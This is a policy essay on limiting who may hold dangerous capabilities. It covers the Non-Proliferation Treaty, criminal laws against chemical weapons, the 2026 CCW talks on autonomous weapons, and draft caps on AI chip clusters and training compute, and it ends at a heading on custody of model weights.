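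Article I bars the five from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping other states make them. Article II bars all other members from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises a share in the equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and no number of warheads, so nobody can date a nuclear-weapon state's breach of it as they could date a breach of Article II by a state that built a bomb.

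The word "control" in Article I matters because one country's weapons can be kept in another. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union objected to plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, which it saw as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 100 to 120 American bombs are now at bases in five or six European countries. The United States considers this lawful because it keeps custody of the bombs in peacetime. Russia makes much the same argument about the weapons it says it has stationed in Belarus.

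Many governments thought the bargain was unequal from the start. When the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to a record published by the IAEA. France, Argentina and Brazil joined in the 1990s, but India never has. It tested a nuclear device in 1974, and its officials later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The cut-off date is nearly impossible to change because any amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

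The table gives SIPRI's (2026) estimates of the nine arsenals for January of each year. The last column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| Holder | Position under the treaty | Usable warheads, 2025 | Usable warheads, 2026 | All warheads, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
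| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | Joined; announced withdrawal in 2003 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

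The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record of limiting how many states own nuclear weapons. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia. The treaty was not the only cause of this restraint, since American security guarantees also gave West Germany, Japan and South Korea less reason to build their own weapons.

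Its record on disarmament is much weaker. The number of warheads has fallen since 1986, when the world had about 70,300, but Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The total still falls each year only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the number of usable warheads grew by roughly 130 during 2025. Much of that increase comes from a revised estimate for Russia, so the figure overstates how many weapons states added that year.

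The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, called this another blow to the "grand bargain" between the two groups. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure more narrowly to a deadlock over Iran, and notes that single regional disputes also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 conference*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

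Growing arsenals are better evidence than the conferences that the bargain is failing. Britain raised the limit on its stockpile in 2021, and Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads in March 2026. States without nuclear weapons have little leverage in response, because they agreed in 1995 to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent and so can no longer demand disarmament in return for renewing it. Some of them have since written another treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. More than 70 states have joined it since 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has.

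### Public or international ownership of the material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state without nuclear weapons to own plutonium if inspectors can account for it. American officials had considered a stricter approach in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, asked a panel led by the public-power administrator David Lilienthal how to control atomic energy. The panel, whose leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone could not stop rival nations from using their atomic industries to make weapons. The same plants could make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would constantly have to guess what an owner intended.

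The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant capable of making bomb material, and license safer work such as small research reactors. A state that built its own enrichment plant would be in violation, and nobody would need to prove that the plant was meant for weapons. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive lead and other countries would have time to react.

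The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946. It made punishment for violators certain and removed the Security Council veto in such cases. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls began to work. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first, destroying them within three months, and settling the controls afterwards. It also distrusted Western motives, as Chesterman notes, and without a veto it could expect to be outvoted by America's friends. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in 1949.

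Historians disagree about whether a more generous offer could have succeeded. Baruch's changes made Soviet agreement less likely, but the question of which side would act first was probably the greater obstacle, and the original report had not solved it. The United States would not disarm in exchange for a promise, and Stalin, who already had a bomb programme, would not stop it and open the country to foreigners while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower took almost the opposite approach with "Atoms for Peace", which Chesterman describes as spreading materials and expertise widely in exchange for promises not to seek the bomb.

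Public ownership did work inside one country, the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a government commission the sole owner of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Companies could run plants as contractors but could not own the fissile material they produced. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. In 1964 it let them own the fuel too, because the power industry was growing, the government no longer wanted to finance its fuel, and licences could control who held the material almost as well as government ownership could.

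The United States still limits private ownership through licensing. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites US limits on private uranium holdings as a precedent for controlling weapons made from civilian products, and says these limits reflect the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The precedent is useful, but the American licensing system is older than the treaty. The 1946 monopoly was also unusually easy to create, because the government had just built the industry and had very little to take from private owners.

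In Europe, public ownership still exists formally. The 1957 treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, makes civilian fissile material in its member states the property of the Community. But whoever has properly acquired the material may use and consume it without any limit except the treaty's safeguards, and gains or loses if its value changes. Euratom does not own material for defence, such as the plutonium in French warheads. Most of the actual control comes from Euratom's inspectors and from its supply agency, which has the right to conclude fuel contracts, and both could exist without the Community's legal title.

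### Criminal law against private holders

A state can keep its own promise while someone on its territory builds a weapon. The UN Security Council addressed this problem with Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also forbid attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. States must also account for dangerous materials and guard them.

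The resolution needed no ratification, and some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were legislating for every other country. It lets each government decide what counts as appropriate and effective. More than 180 governments have reported on their laws to the Council's committee. These reports show that the laws exist but give much less evidence of whether police enforce them.

Many legislatures copied the chemical weapons treaty into national law. The statutes of Kiribati, published by PacLII, and of India, published by Indian Kanoon, both repeat the general purpose criterion almost word for word. This keeps national law as broad as the treaty, which can be too broad for criminal cases. American prosecutors used such a statute against a woman who put irritant chemicals where a romantic rival would touch them. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, holding that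 Congress had not meant the statute to cover a local assault. British cases have been closer to the law's aim. The first person convicted of producing a chemical weapon went to prison in 2010, and in 2015 a court jailed a man who had tried to buy ricin from an undercover agent.

Criminal law faced its hardest test before Resolution 1540 existed, from a Japanese religious movement called Aum Shinrikyo. The movement had wealthy followers, trained chemists and a factory meant to produce tonnes of nerve agent, which never worked as planned. In June 1994 its members released nerve gas in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

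Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not yet ratified it, and no Japanese law made it a crime to make or possess nerve agent. Police had found chemical traces near the group's compound months before the subway attack. If possession had been a crime, they would have had clearer grounds for a search, though they were also reluctant to move against a registered religion. Parliament outlawed making and possessing nerve agent within weeks of the attack.

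Aum's biological programme suggests that a statute would not have prevented the attack. Japan had outlawed biological weapons in 1982, but the group still tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo. Technical failures seem to have protected the public, since the police did not notice the attempts. Prison was also unlikely to deter a leader who preached the end of the world. Laws against murder had not stopped the group either, and courts later sentenced 13 members to death, mostly for that crime.

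National law has another gap, because a government that orders a weapons programme will not prosecute itself. Lawyers and scientists in the Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, drafted a treaty to close this gap. According to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, the treaty aimed to create "individual criminal liability" under international law, so that courts abroad could try officials as well as terrorists. The OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* cites the 1984 torture convention as a precedent. Britain relied on that convention when Spain sought the extradition of Chile's former president Augusto Pinochet. States have not adopted the draft treaty.

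### What each kind of limit needs

| Limit | What it needs in order to work | Where that was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban for everyone | Owners willing to give the weapon up, and a way to count what they destroy | Nuclear weapons; the Soviet biological programme |
| Ban for all but a few | Benefits that keep the other states from building their own | India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea |
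| International ownership of material | Few production sites, and agreement before rivals have programmes of their own | The UN in 1946 |
| Criminal law | Police who can detect a private programme, and a government that is not running one itself | Japan before 1995 |

A ban for everyone is the best choice when the states that own the weapons can be persuaded to accept it, because no group gets privileges that others resent. It is also slow. The United States took 26 years from the chemical convention's entry into force to destroy its last declared weapon. A ban with exceptions can start while the owners are still unwilling to disarm, as the nuclear treaty did, but the states denied the weapons will expect something in return for as long as the ban lasts. Drafters who choose a ban with exceptions should attach dates and numbers to the owners' promises as well as to everyone else's.

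International ownership would give the clearest warning of a violation, but it is the hardest to obtain. The best time to propose it is before companies and armed forces have built their own plants, but that is also when governments have the least evidence that they need it. Criminal law is the quickest to introduce and can be combined with any of the other approaches. The chemical and biological weapons conventions already require members to apply their prohibitions to people on their territory, so drafters can build on those duties without waiting for a new treaty.

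## Limiting autonomous weapons

No treaty yet limits who may own autonomous weapons. The closest is a text that government experts wrote in Geneva between 2024 and 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Under its two-tier approach, states would renounce any autonomous weapon that nobody could use lawfully and accept conditions on the rest. Diplomats therefore need not choose between banning the whole technology and leaving it unregulated. How much the text would restrict autonomous weapons depends almost entirely on how many fall under the ban.

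### What the text requires

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent most of the three years editing one running draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. The group changed it several times before adopting a final report on 4 September 2026.

The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and some technology "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the system's operator. The December draft had required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the looser wording may matter. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not integrated with it, because the battery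 can fire without the data. But in a modern network, any of several sensors may find the target for any of several weapons. Read literally, the new definition could make all those sensors parts of a weapon, and states might then have to review the legality of each one. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old.

The December draft bans the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects soldiers cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also bans aiming them at civilians. All of this is already illegal with any weapon, so the ban mainly clarifies existing law.

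One clause in that draft does deal with ownership. States "shall refrain from" making, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. They may keep, acquire or transfer a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, and must destroy these when they no longer need them. The 1997 landmine treaty has a similar exception. The Geneva exception does not cover manufacture, so a laboratory testing a defence against a banned drone could perhaps buy one but not build one. The clause also does not specify a number or require declarations.

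Its larger weakness is the test of lawfulness, because almost any weapon can comply with the laws of war somewhere. A swarm that cannot tell a farmer from a soldier would be unlawful in a village but might be lawful against a column of tanks in an empty desert, so its owner could keep it. The general purpose criterion for chemical weapons works better because it depends on what a stock is for, and an army has few legitimate reasons to own tonnes of nerve agent.

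The conditions on lawful systems centre on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the December draft, states should place each system under a responsible chain of command and be able to switch it off. They should also limit its targets, area, running time and number of attacks, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. For example, a commander could send out a drone for two hours, over a square five kilometres wide, to attack at most ten tanks. This could satisfy the conditions even if no human looks at any of the targets before the drone strikes.

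The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also asked the experts to restore a rule, dropped from the draft by July, that limited these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is always a military object, but a bus used to carry troops may be full of civilians again by the time a drone reaches it.

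The experts instead removed more requirements from the draft agreement. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes about 15 hours of closed-door editing in which American and Russian diplomats, with about ten lawyers on each side, struck out requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans verify targets found by AI. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. France listed the limit on systems changing their own missions among the missing elements.

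According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of those deleted. Donald Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026. American diplomats may therefore have wanted to avoid committing internationally to rules their government was about to relax.

### Three hard cases for the definition

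A landmine attacks without an operator, but it does not obviously identify or select a target. A pressure plate reacts to the weight of a soldier, a child or a cow. Newer mines are harder to exclude from a definition of autonomous weapons. Russia's POM-3 has a seismic sensor that detects footsteps, and a mine whose software could tell people from animals would be identifying a target in any ordinary sense. The Pentagon's directive avoids the question by excluding mines. A treaty could do the same, since other agreements cover mines, but it would need to specify whether the exclusion applies to mines with software.

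Many warships carry an automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, to shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The gun counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even though destroying a missile kills nobody, because the definition depends on what a system can do, and the gun can also fire at aircraft and small boats. It is lawful, however, and would be subject only to the conditions. The gun is also the best argument for one of the September deletions, because requiring a human to verify every target would have made it useless unless the rule had an exception for missile defence.

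Drones that lose their radio link are the most important case, because jamming is common in Ukraine and gives both armies a reason to automate. A drone probably falls outside the definition if the pilot has already chosen a tank and the software only steers the last few hundred metres, since a human selected the target. If the software can look for a new target after the link fails, the drone falls inside the definition, even while the link is working. An inspector would see the same airframe in both cases, and the owner could change the drone's legal status with a software update.

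Autonomous weapons may already have been used in combat. The Dutch peace organisation PAX cites UN investigators who reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used Kargu drones programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. The investigators did not establish whether a drone had killed anyone while operating this way.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 members ready to negotiate from the draft, just over half. During the conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist, a legal news service, describes those 98 as supporting a treaty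 or merely being open to negotiating one.

| Participant | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Voluntary norms, and several more years of expert work on how existing law applies |
| Russia | No new restrictions; each state decides how to keep humans in control |
| China | Rules developed inside the CCW, under a mandate that every member accepts |
| India | More discussion, without stigmatising the technology or hindering research |
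| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within one year |
| ICRC | Negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027, with a ban on systems that target people |
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding treaty, with prohibitions on anti-personnel systems |

China's position is formally more restrictive than Russia's. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described these as systems that nobody can stop once they start and that evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China.

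*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal's wording changed during the week. A majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

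The members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide whether it is binding only after drafting it. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The campaigners have the better case, because although the mandate permits a binding treaty, every opponent will still have a veto in 2028, as it did in 2026.

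### Does existing law suffice?

Russia mainly argues that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. Russia also thinks autonomous weapons could help armies follow these rules. That is possible, since software does not panic or take revenge. A ban written too early could also prevent some improvements in accuracy.

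The argument fails for two reasons. First, existing law does not specify how long or how far a commander may let a machine choose targets alone. The United States conceded part of this in September, when its delegate said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. Second, the laws of war govern armed conflict, so they do not restrict who may own a weapon in peacetime or what criminals and police may do with it. In 1995, states facing a similar choice over blinding lasers decided that general principles were not enough.

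The CCW has not banned a weapon since that protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the CCW has gone 30 years without a new law regulating weapons. Its members did, however, agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now look elsewhere.

### Treaties made outside consensus forums

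Governments have previously bypassed forums that require consensus. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only to restrict landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban on anti-personnel mines, which 122 states signed in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and that treaty opened for signature in 2008. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013, but the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by a vote five days later.

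Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions, in 2023. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. In 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had promised not to use them.

Members have also started to leave. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they might need mines to stop an invasion. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

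The landmine treaty's withdrawal rules probably influenced when members left. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters meant to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but the clause also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

A treaty on autonomous weapons made in this way could set a clear ban on anti-personnel systems, and its members would probably comply for as long as they felt safe. It would almost certainly not bind the United States or Russia. Campaigners who start a separate process also cannot count on all 98 states, because not every supporter of a treaty wants to leave the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks, and South Korea wants all the major states to take part.

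### Small drones as weapons of mass destruction

The strongest reason to limit ownership, and not only use, is Kallenborn's point that a drone swarm could kill on the scale of some chemical weapons. With most weapons, an attacker needs more people to kill more people. An army that flies 10,000 drones by remote control needs thousands of pilots. If the drones find their own targets, a handful of people could launch them all. If one in ten drones killed somebody, the attack would kill about 1,000 people, many times the toll of Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas.

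Stuart Russell has said that a shipping container could hold a million autonomous weapons. A 40-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each weapon, less than a pack of cards. Nobody is known to have built a lethal drone that small. A folding camera drone with a small explosive charge takes up roughly a litre, so tens of thousands would fit. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, mostly piloted, which suggests that manufacturing capacity is no longer the main obstacle.

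Sceptics can point out that artillery and rifles have killed far more people than gas has, yet nobody classes them as weapons of mass destruction. Drones also kill one or a few people at a time, so no particular number of them clearly amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. A thousand drones spread among a hundred platoons are ordinary weapons, but they may not be if one person commands them all. Jammers, nets and interceptors stop many drones, though jamming works less well against drones that need no radio link. The comparison with weapons of mass destruction is most convincing for attacks on undefended civilians, where the attacker could also choose individual victims, unlike with a nuclear bomb. PAX notes that the Kargu drone can use facial recognition.

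Russell argues that a promise by states would not be enough, and that governments should also stop private groups from assembling these weapons out of civilian products. The ICRC also worries that armed groups and criminals will get the weapons. The December draft does little to prevent this. Under the draft, states are to prevent violations of international law by people under their jurisdiction, but they do not have to make possession a crime, whereas Resolution 1540 requires this for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

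Ownership rules cannot stop a determined person from turning a single drone into a weapon, because anyone can buy a civilian drone and free software can already recognise people in a video. But the danger of mass killing comes from converting thousands, which takes bulk orders, money, storage space and a large supply of explosives. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries, launched them deep inside Russia and damaged bombers at several air bases. The attack showed that small drones can cross a guarded border unnoticed, but it took a state agency about 18 months to prepare.

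A workable rule would exempt hobbyists and focus on large quantities. Governments could make it a crime to possess armed autonomous drones, require sellers to report unusually large orders, and keep strict licences for explosives and detonators. Some groups would split their orders among many shops, and a state that arms militias abroad would ignore the rule. The Security Council could still require every government to adopt these measures, and the United States and Russia have less reason to veto a rule that doesn't restrict their own arsenals.

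## Limiting who may hold AI chips and model weights

Most proposals to limit AI hardware leave small owners alone and put conditions on large quantities, as a rule on bulk orders of drones would. A single AI chip is of little use for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands.

Chips suit such a rule because nobody can copy one the way they can copy a file. Each costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Few firms can make one. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML of the Netherlands alone supplies the machines that print their finest patterns. Nobody could build a rival supply chain in secret, so inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from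 the factory to its first owner.

### A limit of 16 chips

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to an international technical body. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

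Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one job. Memory counts too, with a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. A laboratory could therefore keep two servers with eight H100s each in the same place, but a third would bring all three under the rule. Newer chips exceed the limit in smaller numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates one Google TPUv7 chip at about 2.3 H100s, so seven of them exceed it.

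Under the draft, owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, under inspection, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. This is closer to Britain's licences for nerve agent than to the international ownership that American officials proposed for uranium in 1946. Governments would have 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, update their registers every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

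Separate limits apply to training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody needs permission.
- Owners may go on using models that predate the agreement, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

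The ban would apply at compute levels far below those of today's frontier models. Our World in Data, a statistics site, reported in December 2026 that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 940 times the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff. It says limiting abilities would be preferable to limiting compute, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late.

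### How long 16 chips take

The training limits depend on the chip limit. Inspectors would not see what people do with 16 unmonitored chips, so the number has to be small enough to make an illegal run impractically slow. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that they achieve half of that speed:

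16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The assumptions favor someone trying to cheat. At a more typical 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the two runs would take 18 days and five years. The next table applies the drafters' assumptions to other cluster sizes and adds their timetable for registering clusters of each size.

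| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The timetable in the last column is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster. It allows two years to find clusters of 50 H100s, but a hidden cluster of that size could finish a banned run in about eight months. MIRI concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, which alone draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

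### What better algorithms do to the limits

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. Work that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 3.7 × 10²², and 16 chips would finish it in 27 days instead of two years.

| Years of progress | FLOP for the same result | Time on 16 H100s | Chips that would still need two years |
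| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 731 days | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |

A few months into the fifth year, the run needs less than 10²² FLOP, and its developer no longer has to report it. The last column shows why regulators could not simply keep lowering the chip limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fourth year a limit that gave the original protection would cover some home computers.

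The threefold rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all between roughly three and four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says tenfold or more a year is possible, which would bring the run under 10²² FLOP in two years. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a sixtyfold rate but gives reasons to think this is too high.

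Small clusters may benefit less than these averages imply. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from methods that help more as compute grows. Methods that help equally at every scale gave a combined improvement of less than tenfold. If that pattern continues, someone with 16 chips will fall behind the schedule in the table. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as moderate evidence that limiting research without limiting compute would fail, which supports having a chip rule.

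The draft also bans research that makes training more efficient, because the chip limit cannot prevent such research. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, half the number the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. Muon, a training method that came out of this work, has since been used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. As of April 2026, four recent contributions to the contest had come from AI agents.

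### The 2023 treaty and thresholds in law

The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in MIRI's draft also appears in an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which calls it a "Moratorium Threshold" and would start regulation at a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. Miotti's treaty is broader in one respect, because it would ban possessing, using and transferring a model above the upper threshold as well as training it. A ban on possession was easier to propose in 2023. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so everyone who had downloaded one would have been violating such a ban. Scher and colleagues leave the old models legal because they see no feasible way to stop people using them.

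Miotti's treaty is weaker on hardware. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate an inspection agency later. The treaty's definition of FLOP also counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, which leaves a loophole because developers do most large training runs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by counting either every operation or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

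Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in later proposals, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table adds three laws and converts limits on computing speed into equivalent numbers of H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

| Text | Duties begin at | Training banned above | Rule on hardware |
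| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments report large concentrations |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Pause button, 2025 | Not set | 10²⁵ FLOP | No size limit set |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s; ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre's plan, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s; ban above about 100,000 |
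| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | No ban | None |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No ban | Owners report clusters above about 100,000 H100s |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No ban | None |

The compute threshold in Miotti's proposed ban rose a thousandfold in two years, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The new threshold would barely permit GPT-6 Astra and would stop only larger training runs, so companies would lose much less by accepting the ban. But setting it there assumes that no model trained with that much compute or less is dangerous.

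The laws do not limit who may own or train anything. A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its maker must then assess the risks and report serious incidents. Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the thresholds it examined all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check them. The European Commission can change its threshold, but the act has no formula for doing so. Advisers have already recommended raising it to 10²⁶, which would spare companies whose models are no longer near the frontier. MIRI worries instead that a model of fixed size becomes more capable each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

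### Custody of weights

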